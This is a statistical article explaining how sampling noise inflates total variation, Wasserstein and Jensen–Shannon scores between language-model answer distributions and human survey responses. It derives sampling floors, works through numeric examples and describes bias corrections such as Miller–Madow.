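# Finite-sample bias in divergence scores between model outputs and human response distributions

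## What the scores compare: human samples, model outputs and three distances

A divergence score measures how far a language model's answers to a survey question are from the answers people gave. Researchers compute such scores to find out whether a model can stand in for survey respondents, or whose opinions its output resembles. They take the share of people who chose each option and the share the model gives to each option, and put both lists into a distance formula, which returns zero when the lists match. But the people are nearly always a sample from a larger population, so their shares differ slightly from the population's. These differences increase the distance on average, and that average increase is the score's finite-sample bias.

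A perfect simulator is a model whose answer distribution exactly equals that of the human population. Nobody has one, but it is a useful hypothetical because its true distance from the population is zero. Suppose the adults of some country split evenly across a question's four options, and the perfect simulator gives each option a probability of exactly 25%. If a pollster interviews 100 of these adults at random, the chance that exactly 25 choose each option is about one in a thousand. A more ordinary result would be 29, 22, 27 and 22, and against those shares the perfect simulator scores 0.06 on total variation distance (defined below) instead of 0. Over many samples of 100, its average score is about 0.07, and no improvement to the model could lower it.

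Real samples can be much smaller than 100. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, compared eight models with subgroups of Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing panel of US survey respondents, and included every subgroup with at least 20 people. They report that noise in the small subgroups produces spurious findings unless the analyst corrects for it.

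### Four distributions behind one number

Let $p$ be the population's answer shares and $\hat p$ the shares in the sample. Let $q$ be the model's own answer distribution and $\hat q$ the researcher's estimate of it. The researcher wants to know the distance between $p$ and $q$ but computes the distance between $\hat p$ and $\hat q$.

*Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) gives a small example of how a human sample can differ from the true distribution. The true distribution over three options is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), and a sample of four people gives (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). No sample of four people could match the true distribution, because each share must be a multiple of 0.25. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work on models that represent human disagreement, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) write the goal as a match between $q$ and $p$ and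 note that $p$ is itself uncertain because it comes from human observations.

The model's distribution $q$ is defined only once the researcher has fixed the prompt and the settings. *Model-Free Assessment* treats a change of settings as a change of simulator, which seems right. It also defines its discrepancy with $\hat q$ rather than $q$, on the grounds that a user has a fixed budget of queries. This is defensible if the user will only draw that many answers, because the noise is then part of what the user gets, but $q$ is the better target for judging the model itself.

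### Getting a distribution out of a model

There are three common ways to obtain $\hat q$, and they differ in how much noise they add.

A language model writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. If the options are labelled A to D, a researcher can read off the probabilities of those four letters right after the question and rescale them to sum to one. This involves no sampling, so it adds no sampling noise. However, *Survey Response Generation* (2025) points out that many providers return only the most probable tokens, so an option can end up with no probability. Options longer than one token can also require many passes through the model. According to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), scoring 300 three-letter airport codes this way takes 300 to 900 passes per distribution.

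Repeated sampling works on any model. The researcher asks the question $k$ times, often with a different persona (a short description of an imaginary respondent) in each prompt, and counts the answers. The counts are noisy in the same way as a poll of $k$ respondents. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) measured this noise in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. One of their methods had models write out a sequence of 30 answers, so they also drew 30 answers from the true human distribution and scored those. Sampling noise alone produced a mean total variation distance of 0.115, while GPT-4 scored 0.278 by the same method. Subtracting 0.115 from GPT-4's score would overcorrect, since noise adds less to a score that is already large, but 0.115 is not negligible next to 0.278.

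The model outputs can contribute more sampling noise than the human responses. In *Wrong Together* (2026), which tests six models against national survey results, the median standard error (the typical size of a sampling error) was about 0.025 for the model outputs and 0.016 for the human responses. Including the models' noise left about a fifth of the contrasts that had looked resolved unresolved. Sampling more model outputs reduces this noise and costs less than conducting more interviews.

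The third way is to ask the model to state the percentages in a single reply, such as "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%". Rennard and Xypolopoulos used a variant in which the model distributes 1,000 hypothetical respondents over the options. The reply is still a single estimate of the distribution, not a sample of 1,000 answers. Stated percentages have no counting noise, but they can change from one call to the next when the settings allow randomness. Measuring that variation requires repeating the call.

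The three methods estimate different distributions, not the same $q$ with different amounts of noise. For GPT-4, Meister and colleagues found a mean distance of 0.229 with stated percentages and 0.550 with raw token probabilities. A guess of equal shares scored 0.363, so GPT-4 beat it with stated percentages but not with raw token probabilities.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o a target of 70% A and 30% B and asked for one draw per call. All 200 calls returned A. When asked to describe the distribution instead, the model answered 70 and 30. On 100 opinion questions from Pew surveys, pooling one answer from each of 100 personas gave a total variation distance of 0.46, against 0.22 for one stated distribution. More calls would not close that gap. In a repeat test, 57% of the persona–question pairs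 produced the same answer in all 50 calls. A model that always gives the same answer has almost no sampling noise, so a large distance means its $q$ is far from $p$.

Stating the distribution does not always work better than sampling. *BehaviorBench* (2026) finds that most general-purpose models do better with stated distributions, but Centaur-70B, one of the "behavior foundation models" it tests, ranked second when sampled and last when it had to state the distribution. A score is therefore incomplete without its readout method, and correcting for sample size cannot fix a bad choice of method.

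### Three distances, worked by hand

Suppose a question has four options, running from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The human shares are $p = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$ and the model's are $q = (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10)$. The example ignores sampling for now.

Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences in share:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_i |p_i - q_i| = \tfrac12(0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.15) = 0.20$$

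Total variation distance (TV) runs from 0 to 1. Rennard and Xypolopoulos describe it as the share of respondents who would have to change their answers to match the other distribution. In their example, the US population splits 0.34, 0.40, 0.26 on whether people worry a lot, a little or not at all about paying bills, and people earning $100,000 or more split 0.12, 0.43, 0.45. The TV is 0.22, so 22% of the high earners would have to change their answers to match the population.

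TV ignores the order of the options. The Wasserstein distance ($W_1$) uses it. Add up the shares from the left to get cumulative shares $P_j$ and $Q_j$ (the fraction who chose option $j$ or an earlier one), then sum the absolute gaps over the $K$ options:

$$W_1(p,q) = \sum_{j=1}^{K-1} |P_j - Q_j| = |0.25-0.40| + |0.50-0.70| + |0.75-0.90| = 0.50$$

On average, each respondent would have to move half a step along the scale. If the model's shares were (0.40, 0.10, 0.30, 0.20) instead, the TV would still be 0.20, but $W_1$ would drop to 0.20 because the surplus on the first option is now next to a shortage.

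That is an advantage only when the answers have a real order. OpinionQA, a widely used collection of Pew questions, assigns numbers to all its answer sets, but Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) judge in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* that only about 40% of them have an ordinal structure. For example, one question asks what is better for a woman who wants a top executive job, and the dataset codes having children early, waiting, and having none as 1, 2 and 3.

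Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) comes from information theory. The entropy $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ measures how spread out a distribution is. Averaging two different distributions gives something more spread out than they are on average, and JSD is the increase:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac12 H(p) - \tfrac12 H(q)$$

Here the average of the two distributions is (0.325, 0.275, 0.225, 0.175), with entropy 1.361. Their separate entropies, 1.386 and 1.280, average 1.333. The JSD is the difference, 0.028. Like TV, it ignores the order of the options, and it stays finite when one distribution assigns an option zero probability.

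### Why published values rarely line up

The 0.028 is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms, the same pair gives 0.040. The maximum also depends on the base. For two distributions, it is 0.693 in nats and 1 in base 2, according to *Jensen–Shannon Divergence (JSD)*, a documentation page for the infomeasure software package. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* reports a divergence of 0.64 between single sampled choices and stated distributions, which would be 92% of the maximum in nats and 64% in base 2.

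Many studies then take the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, because it obeys the triangle inequality (going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter) and the divergence does not. Others divide $W_1$ by the length of the scale, so that scores range from 0 to 1 however many options a question has. Some subtract the result from 1 and call it alignment. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) does both, averaging $1 - W_1/(K-1)$ over questions.

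| Convention | Value for the same pair |
|---|---|
| JSD, natural logarithm | 0.028 |
| JSD, base 2 | 0.040 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance, natural logarithm | 0.167 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance, base 2 | 0.201 |
| TV | 0.200 |
| $W_1$, unit steps | 0.500 |
| $W_1$ divided by scale length (3) | 0.167 |
| One minus $W_1$ divided by scale length | 0.833 |
| One minus JSD, base 2 | 0.960 |

The alignment of 0.96 in the last row can mislead, because it looks nearly perfect even though a fifth of the respondents would have to change their answers. JSD behaves roughly like a squared difference, so moderate gaps produce very small values. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), a study of security surveys, found that model–human alignment was consistently higher when measured as one minus JSD than with a score built from the chi-square statistic. Subtracting from one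 also reverses the direction of the bias, so a distance that is too large on average becomes an alignment that is too low.

Smaller choices also matter. Merzlyakova and colleagues divide $W_1$ by the scale range and take the Jensen–Shannon distance in base 2, so both run from 0 to 1, but they exclude the "Refused" option only from $W_1$. One model's multiple-choice answers scored 0.20 on normalized $W_1$ and 0.41 on the Jensen–Shannon distance.

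*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) rescales TV so that 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than a flat guess. The basic formula divides by the distance between the human shares and the flat guess. That distance is zero for the evenly split question above, so *SIMBENCH* divides by that distance's average over the whole dataset instead.

Researchers currently use these scores with human samples of very different sizes. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) use JSD to compare model outputs with responses from 14,704 people in the US General Social Survey and 91,774 in the World Values Survey. Rennard and Xypolopoulos use TV with subgroups as small as 20.

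### Plug-in estimates, bias and variance

All of these scores are plug-in estimates, meaning that the researcher puts the observed shares into the formula in place of the unknown population shares. If the researcher repeated the same survey many times with fresh respondents and computed the score each time, the scores would vary. Their variance is the average squared gap between a score and the mean of all the scores. Their bias is that mean minus the true distance.

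A simple example has two options, an evenly split population and two respondents. Half the time the respondents disagree, the sample shares are 50–50, and a perfect simulator scores a TV of 0. The other half of the time they agree, the shares are 100–0 or 0–100, and the simulator scores 0.5. The share choosing the first option is right on average because overestimates and underestimates cancel, but TV counts errors in both directions as positive. Its mean is therefore 0.25 when the true distance is 0, a bias of 0.25. Its variance is 0.0625, so its standard deviation is also 0.25.

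Averaging over many questions reduces variance but not bias. With 1,000 such questions and two fresh respondents for each, even a perfect simulator would have an average score very close to 0.25, with a narrow error bar.

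## Why sampling noise makes the distances too large

Sampling noise can raise the average $W_1$ and Jensen–Shannon divergence, as it raised the average TV in the two-respondent example. It never lowers the average of any of the three, whatever the sample size or the model. The proof of this also shows why the Jensen–Shannon distance needs separate treatment.

### The direction of the error

Suppose a yes/no question splits the population evenly, and two surveys find 40% and 60% answering yes, which average to the true 50%. A model with a yes share of 50% has a TV of 0.10 from each survey, so its average score is 0.10 although its true distance is 0. A model with a yes share of 30% has TVs of 0.10 and 0.30, which average to its true distance of 0.20. Noise therefore raises the average when the surveys fall on both sides of the model's share, but the errors cancel when the surveys all fall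 on one side.

Mathematicians call a function convex if its value at the average of two points is never more than the average of its values at those points. Its graph curves upwards or runs straight. Jensen's inequality extends this from two points to any random quantity. For a convex function $f$ and random sample shares $\hat p$,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\hat p)] \ \ge\ f(\mathbb{E}[\hat p]),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over repeated samples. In a simple random sample the shares are right on average, so $\mathbb{E}[\hat p] = p$. If $f$ is the distance to the model, the left side is the average plug-in estimate and the right side is the true distance. (A survey that systematically misses some kinds of people has a further error, which can go in either direction.) It remains to check that each distance is convex in the human shares while the model's shares stay fixed.

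TV is a sum of terms $|\hat p_i - q_i|$. Each term is a V-shaped, and therefore convex, function of $\hat p_i$, and a sum of convex functions is convex, so TV is convex. $W_1$ is also convex, because it sums the terms $|\hat P_j - Q_j|$ and each cumulative share $\hat P_j$ is a sum of the shares $\hat p_i$.

A more general proof for $W_1$ also covers answers without a simple scale. It uses the standard "dual" form of the distance, which Weed and Bach (2017) give in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*. In this form, $W_1$ is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, among all functions that change by at most one unit per unit of distance. For any function chosen in advance, the signed difference in the sample equals the true difference on average. But $W_1$ uses whichever function gives the largest difference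 for the sample in hand, and that function partly reflects sampling noise. The maximum of a set of linear functions is convex, so Jensen's inequality applies again.

JSD takes more care because noise pulls it in two directions. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, review the classical result that a sample's entropy is too low on average. JSD subtracts half the sample's entropy, which makes the result too high. It also adds the entropy of the average of the two distributions, which contains the same sample and is also too low. The second derivative settles which effect is larger. For one option with human share $p$ and model share $q$, it is

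$$\frac{1}{2p} - \frac{1}{2(p+q)} = \frac{q}{2p(p+q)},$$

which is never negative. JSD is therefore convex, and its average plug-in value is at least the true one.

If the model's shares also come from a sample, the same argument applies to them. Noise in the model's answers adds to the excess caused by noise in the human answers, provided the two samples are independent.

### The exception: the Jensen–Shannon distance

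The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). JSD is convex, so sampling noise raises its average. But the square root is concave, so the average distance is lower than the square root of the average JSD. Either effect can be larger, so the estimated distance can be too large or too small on average.

If 5% of people answer yes to a yes/no question and the model gives yes a probability of zero, the true Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.133. With 20 respondents, the plug-in estimate averages only 0.104, because in 36% of samples nobody answers yes and the estimate is 0. The estimated divergence averages 0.0180, slightly above the true value of 0.0176, as the inequality requires.

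This kind of underestimate occurs only in particular cases, such as when the model assigns zero probability to a rare answer. For a perfect simulator, the true Jensen–Shannon distance is zero and the estimate cannot be negative, so the estimate is too large on average, as it is for the other distances.

### Deriving the sampling floor

The excess is easiest to calculate for a perfect simulator, because all of its score is excess. Its average score is the sampling floor.

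For TV, Rennard and Xypolopoulos start from the error in a single share. If a fraction $p_i$ of the population chooses option $i$, the share in a sample of $n$ people has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/n}$. Unless very few people choose the option, the error is close to normally distributed. The average size of a normal error, ignoring its sign, is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, standard deviations. Adding this over the options and halving gives

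$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{TV}(\hat p,p)] \approx \frac12\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\ \sum_i \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

The errors in different shares depend on each other, since a respondent who picks A cannot also pick B. That does not matter here, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

In the running case of four options, even answers and 100 respondents, each share has a standard deviation of 0.0433 and an average absolute error of 0.0345. The average distance due to sampling noise is half the sum of the four errors, or 0.069. This formula relies on a normal approximation, which is good even for small samples. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found by simulation that the formula is at most 4% too high for samples as small as 20 respondents, and it was also accurate on real survey data. For 20 respondents in the running case, the formula gives 0.155 and an exact binomial calculation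 gives 0.152.

The $W_1$ floor follows from the same steps. Each cumulative share $F_j$ is also a share, so its error has the same form:

$$\mathbb{E}[W_1(\hat p,p)] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\ \sum_{j=1}^{K-1} \sqrt{F_j(1-F_j)}.$$

The cumulative shares in the running case are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, so the square roots sum to 1.366. The floor is 0.109 scale steps, or 0.036 of the scale's full length.

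JSD needs a different approach because it has no absolute values to average. Stewart (2019), in *Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, works out the bias of each entropy in the formula. The sample's entropy is too low by about $(K-1)/2n$ nats, and JSD subtracts half of it, which adds $(K-1)/4n$. When the two distributions are equal, the entropy of their average is too low by half that amount, $(K-1)/8n$. What remains is $(K-1)/8n$. If the model's distribution comes from $m$ draws, those add a term of the same form:

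$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{JSD}(\hat p,\hat q)] \approx \frac{K-1}{8}\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right).$$

With exact model probabilities, the second term disappears and the floor in the running case is $3/800$, or about 0.0038 nats. With only 100 draws from the model, the floor doubles to 0.0075 nats. Sampling from the model likewise changes $1/n$ to $1/n + 1/m$ under the square root in the TV and $W_1$ formulas, so 100 draws would raise the TV floor from 0.069 to 0.098.

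The JSD formula leaves out terms that shrink as $1/n^2$, which matter in small samples. With 20 respondents, it gives 0.0188, about 10% below the exact value of 0.0207. The TV formula, by contrast, is slightly too high.

The following floors are for a four-option question with evenly spread answers and exact model probabilities.

| Respondents | TV | $W_1$ (steps) | $W_1$ / scale length | JSD (nats) | Jensen–Shannon distance (nats) |
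|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.155 | 0.244 | 0.081 | 0.0188 | 0.126 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.0038 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.011 | 0.0004 | 0.018 |

### What taking the square root does

When the number of respondents rises from 100 to 1,000, the JSD floor falls by a factor of 10 and every other floor by a factor of about 3.2. Halving the JSD floor takes twice as many respondents, while halving the others takes four times as many.

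This is because JSD behaves like a squared error. A typical error in a share is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so its square is proportional to $1/n$. Taking the root of JSD therefore turns a bias of order $1/n$ into one of order $1/\sqrt n$. *On the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the variation distance for categorical probability distributions* (Corander, Remes and Koski, 2021) bounds JSD from above and below in terms of squared TV, which agrees with this scaling because the root of JSD should then shrink at the same rate as TV.

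The average Jensen–Shannon distance in the last column of the table is slightly smaller than the square root of the average JSD in the column before it. With 100 respondents, the average distance is 0.056, while the square root of 0.00375 is 0.061. Calculating the average distance requires the whole distribution of JSD scores. Stewart shows that for equal distributions the plug-in JSD has a chi-squared limit, the distribution of a sum of squared normal errors. Here it is a chi-squared variable with $K-1 = 3$ degrees of freedom, divided by $8n$. Under this limit, about one survey of 100 respondents in twenty gives a perfect simulator a JSD above 0.0098, more than two and a half times the average JSD.

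The floor should be judged against the differences between models that the researcher hopes to detect, so a tiny floor is not a reason to prefer JSD. For the same 100 people, the floor is 0.0038 for JSD, about half a percent of its maximum, and 0.056 for Jensen–Shannon distance, about 7% of its maximum. But good models also have tiny JSDs.

### Answer patterns and the number of options

Two questions with the same number of respondents can have very different floors. These are the floors for 100 respondents under five answer patterns, again with exact model probabilities.

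| Answers in the population | TV | $W_1$ (steps) | JSD (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over four options | 0.069 | 0.109 | 0.0038 |
| 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.040 | 0.070 | 0.0038 |
| Half on each end of a four-point scale | 0.040 | 0.120 | 0.0013 |
| Half on each of the two middle points | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.0013 |
| Even over ten options | 0.120 | 0.303 | 0.0113 |

For a fixed number of options, the TV floor is highest when answers are spread evenly. It falls when most people agree, because a share close to 0 or 1 varies little from sample to sample. The JSD floor depends mainly on how many options people use and hardly changes with the answer shares. Options that nobody in the population chooses do not count, so the third and fourth patterns have the JSD floor of a two-option question.

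The $W_1$ floor also depends on where the answers lie. If half the people choose each end option, one extra person at the left end puts a hundredth of the sample three steps out of place. That person would be only one step out of place if the same split were between the two middle options. The $W_1$ floor is therefore three times as high in the polarised case, while the TV floor is the same in both. Polarised questions are common in opinion surveys, so an analyst who takes a $W_1$ floor from a question with moderate answers may set it much too low.

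When answers are spread evenly over $K$ options, the TV floor grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{K-1}$ and the JSD floor in proportion to $K-1$. The $W_1$ floor, measured in steps, also rises with more options, but mostly because the scale is longer. Divided by the scale length, it is 0.036 for four options and 0.034 for ten, again with even answers. Normalized $W_1$ is therefore the easiest of these scores to compare between questions with different numbers of options, at least when their answers are similarly spread.

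### The bias when the model is wrong

A real model differs from the population, and this usually makes the bias smaller than the floor. For TV, $W_1$ and the Jensen–Shannon distance, the bias can never exceed the floor because these distances obey the triangle inequality. The distance from the sample to the model is at most the distance from the sample to the population plus the distance from the population to the model. The first of these two terms averages to the floor over repeated samples, so the mean score is at most the floor plus the true distance.

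A yes/no question shows how the bias shrinks. With two options, TV is just the absolute difference between the two yes shares. Let the true human share be 0.5 and the model's share be off by $\delta$. With 100 respondents the sample share has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.05, so the measured difference is approximately normal with mean $\delta$ and standard deviation 0.05. Taking the absolute value folds the negative part of this distribution over onto the positive side. The result is called a folded normal, and its mean is

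$$\mathbb{E}|X| = \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-\delta^2/2\sigma^2} + \delta\left[1-2\Phi(-\delta/\sigma)\right],$$

where $\Phi(-\delta/\sigma)$ is the probability that sampling noise reverses the sign of the difference.

| True gap | Average measured TV | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.02 | 0.043 | 0.023 |
| 0.05 | 0.058 | 0.008 |
| 0.10 | 0.101 | 0.001 |

When the model is 10 points away from the true human share, the sample share nearly always falls on the same side of the model's estimate as the true share, so positive and negative sampling errors cancel on average. When the model is only 2 points away, the sample share often falls on the other side. Taking the absolute value then turns a negative difference into a positive one, so the errors no longer fully cancel.

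This makes good models hard to tell apart. Reducing a model's error from 10 points to 5 lowers its average score by 0.043, but reducing it from 2 points to zero lowers the score by only 0.003.

Scores from a single survey are even less reliable for comparing models. Suppose the population's yes share is 0.50, and we score a perfect simulator and a model with a yes share of 0.52 against the same 100 respondents. The perfect simulator gets the worse score in 38% of surveys and ties in another 8%. Its expected lead would reach two standard errors only after about 145 such questions, each with fresh respondents. Even compared with a model whose yes share is 0.60, it scores worse in 14% of surveys.

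With more than two options, the folding happens separately for each share in TV and for each cumulative share in $W_1$. The model in the previous section's worked example has shares of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, so its true TV from the even population is 0.20. Against samples of 100, its TV averages 0.205. Nearly all the excess comes from the two shares that are off by 0.05, rather than the two that are off by 0.15. Adding the full floor of 0.069 to the true distance would give 0.269, which is well above the actual average.

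For the same model, the average $W_1$ matches the true value, 0.500, to three decimals. All three cumulative gaps are large and have the same sign, so sampling noise very rarely changes the sign of any of them. When the signs agree, $W_1$ is the difference between the two groups' mean positions on the scale, and a sample mean is unbiased.

### The general bias of JSD

JSD follows a different pattern. To leading order, the bias in one option is half the second derivative from the convexity proof times the variance of the share. Adding up the options gives

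$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{1}{4n}\sum_{i:\,p_i>0}\frac{q_i(1-p_i)}{p_i+q_i},$$

which is what Stewart's formulas for a single sample reduce to. Model draws contribute a matching term with $p$ and $q$ exchanged and $m$ in place of $n$.

Two cases are easy to check. If the model is perfect, every fraction $q_i/(p_i+q_i)$ is one half, and since the $1-p_i$ add up to $K-1$, the result is the floor, $(K-1)/8n$. If the distributions do not overlap, the model gives zero probability to every option that people choose, so every term in the sum is zero. This result is exact, because any sample from such a population has the maximum JSD of 0.693 from the model.

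The sum has to leave out options that nobody in the population chooses. Including them would add a bias of $1/4n$ for each one, even though their share of every sample is zero and so has no sampling error.

The JSD bias need not fall steadily between these two extremes. For the worked-example model it is 0.0035 nats, only slightly below the floor of 0.0038, whereas the TV bias for the same model is less than a tenth of its floor. This bias raises the average JSD from 0.028 to about 0.031, which is 13% too high. The JSD bias can also exceed its floor. If 90% of people answer yes and the model's yes share is 10%, the formula gives a bias of 0.0021 with 100 respondents, against a floor of 0.0013. This matters little in practice because the true JSD there is 0.368. Each fraction in the sum is at most one, so to this order the bias is never more than twice the floor.

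A nearly constant bias cancels when a researcher compares two good models on the same question, so the average difference between their JSDs is about right. But this does not make the better model easier to identify from one survey. On the yes/no question, JSD ranks the perfect simulator and the model with a 0.52 share almost exactly as TV does, and it ranks the worse model higher just as often.

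### Word frequencies and other long lists

So far the number of options has been fixed and small compared with the number of respondents. Researchers who study open-ended answers may instead compare how often people and models use each word, which gives thousands of "options", most of them rare. Many of these words do not appear at all in a small sample. Farnia and colleagues show the effect on entropy using uniform distributions over 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 items. The measured diversity keeps rising as they draw up to 20,000 samples, and it falls further below the true value when there are more items.

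Word frequencies have what statisticians call a heavy tail: a few words are very common, and a very large number are rare. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the $r$-th most common word is proportional to $r^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is a constant somewhat above 1. Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015), in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, worked out what this does to JSD. The bias is roughly proportional to the number of different words seen divided by the number of words sampled, $N$. With a fixed list the first number stops growing and the bias falls as $1/N$. With a heavy tail, new words keep turning up, and their number grows as $N^{1/\gamma}$. The bias then falls only as

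$$N^{-1+1/\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 1.77$ for English, the exponent is about $-0.44$. Ten times as much text therefore reduces the bias by a factor of only 2.7, and halving the bias takes about five times as much text.

They checked this by drawing pairs of samples from the same distribution, so that any measured divergence was bias. With word frequencies from Google's collection of digitised books and about 100,000 words in each sample, the average JSD was around a tenth of its maximum. With a short-tailed distribution, it was about a thousandth of the maximum. Even with about a billion words per year, bias made up about 10% of the JSD they measured between the English of different years.

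Gerlach and colleagues tried four entropy estimators, including the classical Miller correction, which adds back the leading error term. The alternatives lowered the bias but generally didn't make it shrink faster as the sample grew. One Bayesian estimator did better when the data followed Zipf's law exactly, but not on the real word frequencies. The rate returns to $1/N$ with a related divergence that gives rare words less weight, though this measures a different kind of similarity. They also warn that a standard significance test, which assumes the $1/N$ rate, will tend to show a significant difference between two texts when both come from the same source.

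Shade and Altmann (2023), in *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts*, extend the analysis to texts of unequal length and conclude that the bias is smallest at a particular ratio of lengths, so lengthening the longer text would eventually increase it. For a fixed list of words and two samples from one source, this conflicts with Stewart's result, in which $1/n + 1/m$ falls whenever either sample grows. The two results agree only when the texts are the same length. Shade and Altmann's formula appears to treat the average of the two texts as one pooled text, but JSD gives both texts the same weight regardless of length, so Stewart's version is safer to use.

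### Distances between embeddings

We can also convert each answer into an embedding instead of counting words. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text as a point, with texts of similar meaning close together. The distance between two answers is then the distance between their points, and $W_1$ is the average distance that one set of points must move to match the other. The embedding model in Shade and Altmann's study produces 384 numbers for each passage.

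The number of dimensions matters a great deal. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, prove upper bounds on the average $W_1$ between a sample and its own population, which is the sampling floor. If extreme values are rare enough, a condition that embeddings of limited length always meet, the floor shrinks at least as fast as these rates:

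| Dimensions $d$ | Rate at which the floor shrinks |
|---|---|
| 1 | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| 2 | $n^{-1/2}\log(1+n)$ |
| 3 or more | $n^{-1/d}$ |

They also show with examples that the bounds are close to the best possible. Suppose the population fills a $d$-dimensional cube evenly, and divide the cube into $n$ smaller cubes with sides proportional to $n^{-1/d}$. A sample of $n$ points often leaves about half of the small cubes empty. A fixed fraction of the population in each empty cube is then at least a distance of order $n^{-1/d}$ from any sampled point, and has to move at least that far to match the sample. In ten dimensions, halving this lower bound takes about a thousand times as many answers.

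This is a worst case, and the floor may shrink much faster for survey answers. Fournier and Guillin also give the example of a population concentrated on just two points. Its floor shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ in any number of dimensions, because the only possible error is in the share at each point. The same rate holds for any fixed set of answer options, however many numbers describe each one. Sorting free-text answers into a few categories before computing the distance therefore restores the ordinary $W_1$ floor, but the distance then ignores differences within a category.

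Weed and Bach show that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the number of independent directions in which the points vary, rather than the length of the embedding. If people's answers to a question differ mainly in two or three respects, the floor may fall quite quickly even with 384 numbers per answer. However, the intrinsic dimension cannot be determined from the embedding model, and it will differ between questions.

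The rate at which sampling error shrinks can also seem to change with the sample size. Weed and Bach show that data can look simple at a coarse scale and complicated at a fine one. For example, when answers form a few tight clusters, most of the error in a small sample is in the share of answers in each cluster, and this error shrinks fast as the sample grows. Most of the remaining error is then within the clusters, where it shrinks more slowly. *Minimax Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance* (2018) finds the same behaviour under weaker assumptions. A researcher who measures the floor at 50 and 200 answers and extends the curve to 10,000 could therefore overestimate how far the floor will fall.

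These results give rates but not usable floors, because their constants are unknown or very loose. For embeddings, a researcher has to measure the floor, for instance by comparing random halves of the human answers. A narrow spread between repeated surveys can't replace this measurement. Weed and Bach prove that $W_1$ stays very close to its average from sample to sample, so several surveys of the same size can agree closely on a distance that is much too large.

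## Correcting the estimate

To correct a score, a researcher estimates its finite-sample bias and subtracts the estimate. This is difficult because the bias depends on the model's true distance, which is what the researcher is trying to measure. The methods below address this problem and are listed roughly in order of effort.

We can test a correction on the sample of 29, 22, 27 and 22 answers from the first section. The perfect simulator scores a TV of 0.060, a $W_1$ of 0.080 steps and a JSD of 0.0019 nats against this sample. These scores are slightly below their floors (0.069, 0.109 and 0.0038) because the sample is slightly closer than average to the population distribution. A good correction should therefore bring them just below zero.

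### Adding back the missing entropy

For a single entropy, the classical Miller correction from the previous section (also called Miller–Madow) is

$$H_{MM} = H(\hat p) + \frac{K-1}{2n}.$$

Rennard and Xypolopoulos used the correction to check whether simulated answers are more spread out than real ones. After correction, the simulated distributions had 0.18 to 0.23 nats more entropy than the human ones. For a four-option question with 20 respondents, the correction adds 0.075 nats to the human entropy estimate, so the gap would have looked much larger in small subgroups without it.

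In JSD, a researcher has to correct both the human sample's entropy and the entropy of the average. Correcting only the first subtracts $(K-1)/4n$. In the running case that is 0.0075, twice the floor, and a perfect simulator would then average −0.0038 instead of +0.0038. Correcting both entropies amounts to subtracting the bias formula from the previous section, with the observed shares in place of the population's:

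$$\widehat{\mathrm{JSD}}_{\text{corrected}} = \widehat{\mathrm{JSD}} - \frac{1}{4n}\sum_i \frac{q_i(1-\hat p_i)}{\hat p_i+q_i}.$$

For the test sample, the sum is 1.509, so the correction is 0.0038 and the corrected JSD is −0.0019. If the model's shares come from $m$ draws, the correction also subtracts a matching term with the roles of the model and human distributions exchanged.

The formula should include an option if anyone in the population would choose it and leave it out otherwise. If nobody in the sample chose an option, we cannot tell from the sample whether to include it.

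Refusals are a common case of an option that nobody in a small sample chooses. In the data of Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 0.7% of people refused to answer, while GPT-4o-mini gave refusal a share of 5.1%. If a subgroup of 20 people has the same refusal rate as the population, nobody refuses in 87% of samples. In those samples, leaving refusal out of the sum makes no correction for it, while including it subtracts another $1/(4n)$, or 0.0125 nats. By exact calculation, refusal adds 0.006 nats to the bias, so both choices are wrong by about the same amount. This error is serious because the whole floor for four evenly chosen options is about 0.02 nats at this sample size.

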